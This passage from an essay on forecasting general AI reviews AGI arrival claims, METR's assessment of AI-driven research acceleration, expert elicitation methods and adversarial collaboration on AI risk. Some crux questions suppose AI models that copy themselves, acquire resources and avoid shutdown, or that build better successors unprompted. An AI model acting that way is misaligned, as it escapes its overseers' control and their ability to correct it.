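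Around the same time, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which is famous in mathematics. The company reported that a stronger internal model had found the proof and that Astra had formalised and verified it. The AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with abilities that belong to several systems. The internal model would not count under LEAP's definition, because it was not on sale.

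Astra clearly falls short of HLMI, which includes physical work. It is harder to establish whether Astra meets LEAP's threshold, which depends on where it would rank among professionals in each occupation. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, but these scores don't show how it would rank.

### A prediction that nobody can score

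The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its October 2026 list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027". Benaich gave no definition. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, observes that this was out of character, because Benaich grades his own predictions in public every year. Of the previous year's ten, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

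One of the failed predictions shows why numerical thresholds help. Benaich had predicted that shopping by AI agents would take off, with thresholds of 5% of large retailers' online sales and $5 billion in advertising. Agents did start buying things, but neither figure was high enough to pass, so he marked the prediction wrong. Readers learned that agent shopping existed but was still small. "AGI 2027" has no such threshold, so in a year's time people could still disagree about whether general AI has arrived or is far away.

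Lee defends leaving the definition out. Experts don't agree on one, and choosing a strict or loose definition largely decides the answer, so leaving it out may be more honest than false precision. But a forecaster who is unsure which definition is best can give a separate probability for each of three or four, which would express the uncertainty and still let readers check the result.

### Outside verification

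A company that sells AI is a poor judge of whether it has built general AI, and for a while a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft reflected this. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, and under one clause some of its rights depended on whether general AI had been achieved. At first, OpenAI alone could decide whether it had. Willison (2026) traces the history of the clause, which at one stage included a test based on $100 billion in profits. That test measures commercial success more than intelligence.

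In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved general AI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed this, so OpenAI had a reason to declare early and Microsoft had a reason to resist, which made an outside judge valuable to both.

The arrangement lasted about six months. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged. In April they amended the agreement so that OpenAI would make capped payments through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) concluded that the clause was gone. By the time Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, a panel verdict would no longer have changed what OpenAI paid.

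Outside assessors have made more progress on a narrower question, how much AI is speeding up AI research. Many forecasts of when general AI will arrive depend on the answer, though it doesn't establish whether general AI exists. The estimate that led Lifland and colleagues to forecast earlier dates comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

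METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

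METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI alone would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast, which matches the figure Lifland and colleagues used. If progress is instead 1.4 times as fast, the same calculation gives only 1.3. The choice of models to include therefore greatly affects a number that led to a change in a prominent forecast.

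Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative because, it said, that evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they relied on redacted material. But it reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they cannot see. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

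METR's record of disagreeing with Anthropic is some reason to trust METR. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. For example, the report's staff survey had too small a sample and its questions were too coarse. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

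People who expect general AI soon drew much bigger conclusions from the November assessment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) used METR's finding as part of a case for superintelligence by 2030. METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would stop further acceleration over the next year gives these conclusions some support, but they also require the speed-up to carry over from well-specified tasks to the rest of AI research.

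In November OpenAI announced embedded assessments by METR and three other organisations, with rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring, but not whether a model is general AI.

### Moving the threshold

Sceptics are often accused of changing their criteria for general AI whenever AI meets them. Hours after Huang's post, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accepts that criticism but accuses Marcus of changing his own criteria. He had helped to develop one definition of general AI, then turned to ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Forrester thinks several of those tasks look more like tests of superintelligence.

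Marcus's bet came before Astra, so he didn't invent the tasks in response to it. But someone who has published two standards and picks the harder one when a strong model appears has still made the test harder in practice.

Proponents lower the threshold in a similar way. Huang had already declared once in 2026 that general AI had arrived, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026). If he was right then, general AI could not have arrived with Astra's release. Brockman's "most people's AGI threshold" is also easier to meet than a written definition, because nobody has measured that threshold.

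Changing a test can be reasonable if people discover that a narrower system can pass it, which lowers the likelihood ratio of a high score. A test may also need replacing because AI has saturated it, which Sarma and colleagues note often happens to leading benchmarks within two years of their release. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A sceptic who moves to a new test for these reasons should still admit it if they had predicted that AI would fail the old one.

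It is most important that people say what would count as evidence before they see the result. Marcus and Brundage specified that an AI able to do at least eight of their ten tasks would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks may be too hard, but they make it possible to show that Marcus is wrong. Huang and Brockman did not name a test that Astra could have failed.

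## Structured questioning of experts and forecasters

After writing a precise question about general AI, organisers have to decide whom to ask and how to combine the answers. Structured expert elicitation uses a fixed procedure to get probabilities from experts, because in an open meeting a senior or confident person may sway everyone else. Three of the best-known procedures, Delphi, the IDEA protocol and Cooke's classical model, differ in how much the experts talk to one another and in whether everyone's answer counts equally.

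### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at RAND developed Delphi in the 1950s. In an early exercise they asked experts to take the viewpoint of a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a given amount.

In a Delphi study, experts fill in a questionnaire privately, without meeting. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers, usually the median, the spread and some anonymous reasons, and each expert answers again. After a few rounds, the coordinator reports the final median. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague or to abandon a bad estimate. But seeing the median can still influence experts strongly, and one with a good reason for an unusual answer may move towards it anyway.

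The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi with a discussion in the middle and no attempt to reach consensus. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested it on 14 future measurements at Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one reef. The trial had four steps:

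1. **Investigate.** Seventy-six people looked into the questions and privately gave a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. The researchers rescaled every range to 80% confidence so that people could compare them.
2. **Discuss.** The researchers divided participants at random into eight groups and showed each group its members' anonymous estimates. For ten days the groups exchanged comments by email, and a facilitator asked people with very high or low estimates to explain them.
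3. **Estimate.** Fifty-eight people stayed on and privately confirmed or revised their answers.
4. **Aggregate.** The researchers averaged the answers within each group.

The discussion led participants to correct some plain mistakes. One participant who had guessed 60 starfish per survey tow looked at the data again and changed the guess to 0.6, closer to the measured value of 0.14.

Researchers could score 13 of the 14 questions. Even before the discussion, the typical group was more accurate than the typical individual. Of the 44 people who later changed a best guess, 36 became more accurate overall. The groups' 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time before the discussion and 77% after it. But when a group changed its best guess, the guess improved only about half the time. The trial had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from simply asking people to think again.

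Among the 58 participants in the reef study, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. Pooling all 58 gave no better results than pooling groups of five to nine. For forecasts of general AI, this suggests asking a small, varied panel instead of one eminent researcher. But the reef participants could consult years of monitoring data, and they were forecasting things that would be measured within months.

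### Weighting experts by their record

Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, describe Cooke's classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do better on test questions. Experts answer these test questions, called seed questions, along with the questions of interest. The analyst already knows the answers to the seed questions or will soon learn them.

For each unknown quantity, an expert gives three values. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the first, a 50% chance that it lies below the second and a 95% chance that it lies below the third. These values create four intervals with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). If s is the share of true answers that fell in each interval over N test questions, the analyst computes:

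T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

T is zero when the shares match the stated probabilities, and it grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the chance that an expert whose probabilities were right would get a T at least this large, according to a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near zero means the expert's probabilities are very unlikely to be right.

An expert could be well calibrated just by giving enormous ranges, so the analyst also measures how concentrated her answers are:

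I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ)

Here rₖ is the fraction of the plausible range that interval k covers. On a scale from 0 to 100, the answers 5, 15 and 25 give an information score of 1.22, while the more spread-out answers 30, 50 and 70 give 0.55. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off.

The example below combines calibration and information figures from *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021). It assumes ten test questions, a cut-off of 0.05 and ranges of the same width on every question.

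| Expert | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wide ranges | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 49% |
| B, narrow ranges | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.22 | 0.48 | 51% |
| C, narrow ranges | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.22 | 0.002 | 0 |

Expert C is overconfident. Six of the ten answers fell outside C's 90% ranges, when only one should have. If A puts the chance of general AI by 2030 at 10%, B at 40% and C at 90%, the simple average is 47%, but the weighted average is 25% because C gets zero weight.

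The weights look more precise than they are. In Hanea and Nane's example, experts A and B gave the same answers except for four medians, which B got exactly right. An exact hit counts as falling at or below the median, which made the four intervals look unbalanced and left B with a calibration score of 0.39, compared with A's 0.83. Hanea and Nane warn against concluding from these scores that one expert is much better calibrated. Yet the difference affects the weights, and B's would have been 69% if B had also scored 0.83.

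Cooke and Goossens applied the method to 45 expert panels in fields such as nuclear safety and volcanology. In 27 of them, the weighted combination beat both the equally weighted combination and the best single expert. In another 15, all the weight went to one expert. But they scored the weights on the same questions they had used to set them, which makes the method look better than it is.

In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) ran a fairer test on 33 newer studies. They set the experts' weights using 80% of the test questions and scored the weighted forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 studies on the product of calibration and information. Equal weights were better calibrated, so the advantage came from the narrower ranges that performance weights produced. A planner who needs to know how early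 general AI could plausibly arrive may prefer a wider, better-calibrated range.

### Why test questions are hard to choose for general AI

Good test questions come from the same field as the question of interest and have the same form. Hanea and Nane prefer predictions that can soon be checked, and they regard past facts from a neighbouring field as a last resort. In one of the Delft studies, property managers forecast office rents. The test questions were about rent indices in Dutch cities, and the questions of interest were about the firm's own buildings. The analysts could check both a year later.

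The obvious test questions for general AI are about next year's benchmark scores, revenue or computing power, but Sarma and colleagues doubt that skill at such questions carries over to questions about the next decade. Cooke and Goossens ask whether a decision-maker would want an expert who did badly on the test questions to have as much influence as one who did well. If the test questions are not relevant enough to answer that, they recommend dropping performance weights and reporting the range of views.

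The questions also overlap. If AI progress speeds up unexpectedly, scores in coding, mathematics and computer use will probably all be higher than expected. An expert who misjudged the pace will miss on all of them, and Cooke's formula will count each miss as separate evidence. In simulations reported in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) found that a test that should have rejected 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them when the questions shared a cause. In three real studies, 18 to 21 test questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of questions carries no more information than about 15 independent ones.

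Calleo's correction reduces the penalty for errors with a shared cause, which is right if that cause was a fluke. In AI, however, the shared cause is the pace of progress, which most forecasts of general AI also depend on, so an expert who has misjudged it may deserve less weight. But fifty benchmark questions from the same year still provide only about one independent test of whether the expert understands that pace.

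### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried adding debate and financial incentives to the questioning of experts and forecasters. According to its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months, forecasting risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in teams that mixed the two groups. In the last stage, each team read another team's reasoning. Participants could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The second reward matters because someone rewarded only for accuracy has no reason to share a good argument with a rival.

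Some questions were about when general AI would arrive. Hadshar and the institute reported the median answers. One question was about the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, would affirm that general AI exists.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| Experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |

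Only 27 to 32 superforecasters and 12 to 15 experts answered, and just five of the experts specialised in AI. Forecasting also closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

One team wrote that its members disagreed because they looked back over different lengths of time. Those who expected general AI within a decade extended the trend in recent language models, while the others pointed to about 75 years of optimistic predictions that had underestimated the obstacles. In their written reasons, teams also disagreed about whether general AI needed a new breakthrough or only larger models.

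The arguments changed few minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect this was because people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run.

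That pattern also has an innocent explanation, since someone who expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2040s should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. It is harder to explain innocently why the people most worried about AI also overestimated other participants' long-run forecasts of AI risk. After months of discussion, they apparently still misjudged how many people disagreed with them. In 2023, the institute followed the tournament with a smaller project focused on finding cruxes.

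### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is much larger and involves less argument. Since June 2025 the institute has surveyed the same people in repeated waves, and it plans to continue for three years. At launch, it listed 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answer. Panelists explain their forecasts, and they wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three waves.

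Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, produced the experts' median date of 2050 discussed above. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that general AI exists. Assuming that happens, the superforecasters' median date was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts', and the experts gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters also expected AI time horizons to grow faster than experts did. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The superforecasters' median date for an AI that succeeds on 80% of eight-hour software tasks was 2028, and the experts' was 2030. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave general AI by 2050 less than half the probability that experts did. The two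 exercises used different thresholds, so their dates are not comparable, but superforecasters are no longer the more sceptical group on these questions.

One of the panel's best-known results needs correcting. In the first wave, the institute described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes every human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. The institute reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. But it had asked the experts what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick each scenario as the best match for actual progress. Critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability, and the institute promised to correct its description.

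The published 23% fits two very different beliefs. If every expert expects 23% of the panel to pick "rapid", they may all be certain that most of the panel will not. If they instead expect the panel to be unanimous, 23% is the chance that everyone picks "rapid". The scenario also bundles several achievements, so panelists would have to decide for themselves how to classify an AI that programmed superbly but wrote dull novels.

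### Is a panel without confrontation adversarial?

LEAP brings together people who disagree, but its surveys don't require anyone to answer an objection. In the reef trial, by contrast, a facilitator could ask the person who had written 60 starfish to explain that number. A survey can collect a poor argument and a reply that refutes it in the same month without either writer seeing what the other wrote.

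Choosing panelists from different professions doesn't guarantee opposing camps either. In the first three waves, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave much the same forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between professions, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than the about 20 expected by chance. The disagreement was within professions. For instance, a quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of mathematics' famous Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. Organisers who want opposing camps should therefore recruit people for their views instead of their professions.

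The written reasons partly make up for the lack of confrontation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, people who made similar forecasts gave conflicting explanations. Some thought that high company valuations and the rush to build data centres were signs of a bubble. Others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenues without more staff. This disagreement isn't visible in the median forecast, but it could be a starting point for finding cruxes.

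Repeated waves also show whether events change people's minds. In Waves 1 and 8, the institute asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups halved in nine months, although the institute had not asked them to persuade each other. The initial gap was much smaller than the one over AI risk in 2022, so the two cases don't allow a fair comparison between the effects of news and argument. Still, the result is a reason to ask the same people again after a year of evidence before concluding that they are stubborn.

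LEAP is therefore adversarial only in a weak sense. Panelists make forecasts that others can later score and give reasons that others can criticize, but the criticism has to come from outside LEAP.

### AI forecasters

By late 2026, AI forecasters equalled or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). An AI forecaster is usually a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude with added software that guides it through a long research process. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that one such system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a relatively easy set of forecasting questions.

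The human forecasts in that comparison came from a structured panel. For *ForecastBench* (2024), 39 superforecasters spent nine days on 20 questions each. About halfway through, they began to see and discuss one another's forecasts, much as in IDEA. The benchmark uses the median forecast for each question, which an average of eight people answered. An AI that matches this median can therefore replace a small panel at far lower cost.

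In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) tested an AI forecaster by asking for the probability that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system, from the company FutureSearch, consulted 212 sources and answered 7% after five minutes, at a cost of $8. A competitor's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of accuracy because the two systems may use similar models and the same websites.

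FutureSearch's answer also shows what can go wrong with distant questions. One of its reasons was that halving colds in 14 years "without transformative AI acceleration" would be extraordinarily hard. This leaves out the most important possibility, which is that such acceleration happens. LEAP's experts put the chance of general AI by 2039 at very roughly 20% (a quarter of 80%). If general AI raised the chance of halving colds to 50%, and 7% is right without it, the overall answer would be about 16%. Almost any forecast for 2040 now depends on an implicit forecast about general AI, and good results on questions that resolve within months don't show that a system handles this well.

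Around late 2025 the institute found that AI forecasters also did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Conditional questions ask how likely one thing is if another happens, for example whether general AI will arrive by 2030 if governments restrict the supply of chips. The specialists Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. The effects of a policy are even harder to determine, because people can observe only what happens after the choice they made. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and compare the results.

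AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, as human forecasters have. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and AI then did so. Adding AI forecasters to a panel on general AI would make it faster and let it draw on far more reading, but they might only repeat the human forecasters' mistakes.

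## Adversarial collaboration and the search for decisive questions

Experts on a panel can disagree for years without finding out why. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together on questions or tests that could settle their dispute. Daniel Kahneman coined the term and offered the method as an alternative to the hostile critiques and replies that academics often exchange. In an early example from 2001, he and a critic, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig, designed experiments on a disputed error in how people judge probabilities, with another psychologist, Barbara Mellers, as arbiter.

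The rules of adversarial collaboration require each side to describe the other's view fairly, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues explain in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Before they have the data, the two sides then agree on which results would move each of them towards the other's position. A neutral umpire often enforces the rules. Agreeing in advance matters because people who have already seen an unwelcome result can usually find a reason to discount it.

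Few participants give up their theories. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when scientists were asked whether taking part had changed their own or their opponent's beliefs, about 34% described a change, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated. Some of this last group had learned when their own idea held and when their opponent's did.

No experiment today can show whether general AI will arrive by 2030. People who disagree about it have to look instead for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their forecasts. The useful ones will be settled well before the main question is.

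### The 2023 project

The Forecasting Research Institute tried adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, after participants in its 2022 tournament had failed to persuade one another about AI. The project tested forecasts of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100, not of when general AI will arrive. It defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year.

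The institute recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters and two subject experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. It also recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom it expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls, and the groups also argued on an online forum. The sceptics read Karnofsky's essays on the most important century, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts.

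Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The institute asked for ten-minute forecasts on 33 of the most promising and hour-long forecasts on four questions. Nearly all of the questions would resolve by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. The researchers used these answers to calculate the chance of catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

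| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| "Powerful AI" by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World economy grows over 15% in some year before 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The arguments don't explain all of the small movement in the catastrophe forecasts. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed this to how policymakers and the public had responded to AI risk. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments were starting to react. The sceptics' median rose slightly, towards the concerned group's estimates, but their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

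### What the project shows about timelines

"Powerful AI" meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, which is close to general AI. Both groups thought it would very probably exist by 2100. We can infer little from this about their forecasts for the next few years, because someone who expects powerful AI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2090 could both answer 90%.

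The groups disagreed far more about what would follow. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future about four centuries later than the median concerned participant did, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". Sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, as with self-driving cars, and that AI's physical abilities would lag behind its cognitive ones. They also thought society might hold AI back. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

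The two groups' forecasts for 2030 also suggest that they disagreed less about what AI would soon be able to do than about whether it would start to improve itself. On questions about coding and new mathematics, the median sceptic gave slightly higher probabilities than the median concerned participant. But the sceptics gave only a 2% chance that an AI would, without being asked, write and deploy software better than itself at writing AI software, while the concerned group gave 10%. Erdil and Kokotajlo had much the same disagreement in 2026.

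### Measuring how much a crux matters

One of the two measures the institute used to rank its cruxes was the *value of information*, which is how much a person expects to learn about the main question from the answer to a crux. It depends on how likely each answer is and how far that answer would move the person's forecast.

Call the main event U and the crux C. The distance between a new forecast a and an old forecast b is:

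D(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

This is how much a forecaster expects to gain, on a logarithmic scoring rule, by switching from b to a if a is right. The value of information is the average distance over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

Logarithms give weight to changes among small probabilities. The institute thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

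One of its examples is a concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. She thinks a crux has a 20% chance of happening. Her forecast would fall to 6.2% if it happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. The probability-weighted average is still 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7), as it has to be, because someone who expected to become less worried on average should already be less worried.

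With logarithms to base 10, the two distances are 0.0536 and 0.0025, so:

VOI = 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.0127

She could learn no more from any question than from an oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen. For a 25% forecast, the oracle's answer has a value of 0.244, and the crux has about 5% of that value. That percentage was typical of the best question for each concerned participant. For the sceptics, the typical figure was nearly 10%, but they had much less uncertainty to remove.

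The *value of discrimination* is how much the answer would reduce the disagreement between two people. Their disagreement is the distance in both directions, J = D(a, b) + D(b, a), and the formula compares its present value with its expected value after the crux resolves:

VOD = J now − [w × J if C happens + (1 − w) × J if it does not]

Here w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux, calculated from the geometric mean of their odds. A negative result means they should expect to disagree more.

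### Why the best shared crux closed only 5% of the gap

The strongest shared crux was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a middling pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

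| | Chance of the crux | Catastrophe forecast now | If the crux happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake, sceptic | 15% | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael, concerned | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

The compromise probability of the crux is 22.2%. On the logarithmic measure, their disagreement is 0.493 now, 0.696 if the crux happens and 0.401 if it doesn't. The expected disagreement is 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401, or about 0.466, which is roughly 5% less than today. The institute also expresses this as a reduction of 1.2 percentage points in the 22.7-point gap. Averaging the gaps directly gives a reduction of 1.0 point.

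If METR found these abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more than before, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. The expected convergence comes entirely from the case where METR doesn't find them and Yael becomes a little less worried. Yael herself doesn't expect convergence, since by her own probabilities the average gap afterwards is still 22.7 points. The gap is expected to shrink only because Blake thinks METR is less likely to find these abilities than Yael does.

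A decisive crux needs two people who disagree about whether something will happen but agree about what it would mean for the risk. In the institute's hypothetical example, Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both would raise their estimates to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and lower them to below 1% if it didn't, but Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob 44%. Learning whether the growth occurred would remove 99% of their disagreement. The real participants, however, disagreed about what the evidence would mean. If METR found the dangerous abilities, the median sceptic's forecast would rise to 1%, and the median concerned participant's would be 25%.

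Arithmetic also limits how much sceptics can expect their forecasts to change. A sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance of it ever reaching 1%, because the average of their possible future forecasts would then be higher than 0.1%. A question that resolves by 2030 also covers only seven of the 77 years in dispute.

Some popular topics turned out to be poor cruxes. The median person in both groups would learn nothing about catastrophe from whether US growth averaged at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, or from whether AI wrote academic articles and bestselling apps on its own. These were ten-minute forecasts, and some of the questions may have been badly worded. But even after more thought, ten participants thought growth above 15% would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely and four thought neither.

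The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics wanted to know whether superforecasters would become more worried, and concerned participants wanted to know whether leading researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend, would become less worried. The median sceptic would ignore the alignment researchers, so learning the answer to the second question would, in expectation, widen the typical disagreement by about 10%.

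These rankings apply to catastrophe and may not carry over to arrival dates. Rapid growth driven by automation would be strong evidence that general AI was near, even if people disagreed about whether it made extinction more likely. Organisers who want cruxes about timelines would have to repeat the exercise with arrival by a given date as the main question. They could expect stronger results, because events in 2027 bear more closely on what happens by 2030 than by 2100.

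### Four explanations for the lasting disagreement

Before the project, critics of the 2022 tournament had suggested that the two sides hadn't engaged with each other's arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against this. In a closing survey, each group listed the other side's best arguments in much the same terms as that side used. But a person can summarise an argument without grasping why anyone finds it convincing. The institute didn't ask participants during the project whether their opponents understood them, and some said unprompted that their opponents didn't.

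The weak cruxes suggest that learning what happens by 2030 mostly won't bring the groups' views closer, as it should if they disagreed about the near future. This finding is less secure than it looks, because participants considered one event at a time. Several surprises in the same direction might change their views much more.

There was better evidence that they disagreed about the long run. The institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of at least one of these over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Before 2100, the figures were 7.6% and 35%. Much of the dispute was therefore about when AI would become dangerous. However, nobody has shown that people can forecast a thousand years ahead, and similar totals are weak evidence that the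 groups imagined similar futures.

The last explanation is that the two groups had different worldviews and reasoned from different reference classes. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other species, such as large mammals on most continents, when more intelligent humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, while sceptics wanted real demonstrations. This helps explain why evidence of dangerous abilities was the best shared crux.

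### Objections to the design

The institute chose people who strongly disagreed, so it is not surprising that they still disagreed at the end. The highest final estimate among the sceptics was 2%, and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%. Choosing extremes makes sense for finding cruxes, but it makes the project a poor test of whether argument can persuade people in general, since someone who started at 5% might have moved much more.

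The groups also differed in background. Most sceptics were general forecasters, while the concerned participants were all specialists. A difference in their views could come from their knowledge of AI, their forecasting habits or the people they associated with, and 22 participants are too few to separate these explanations.

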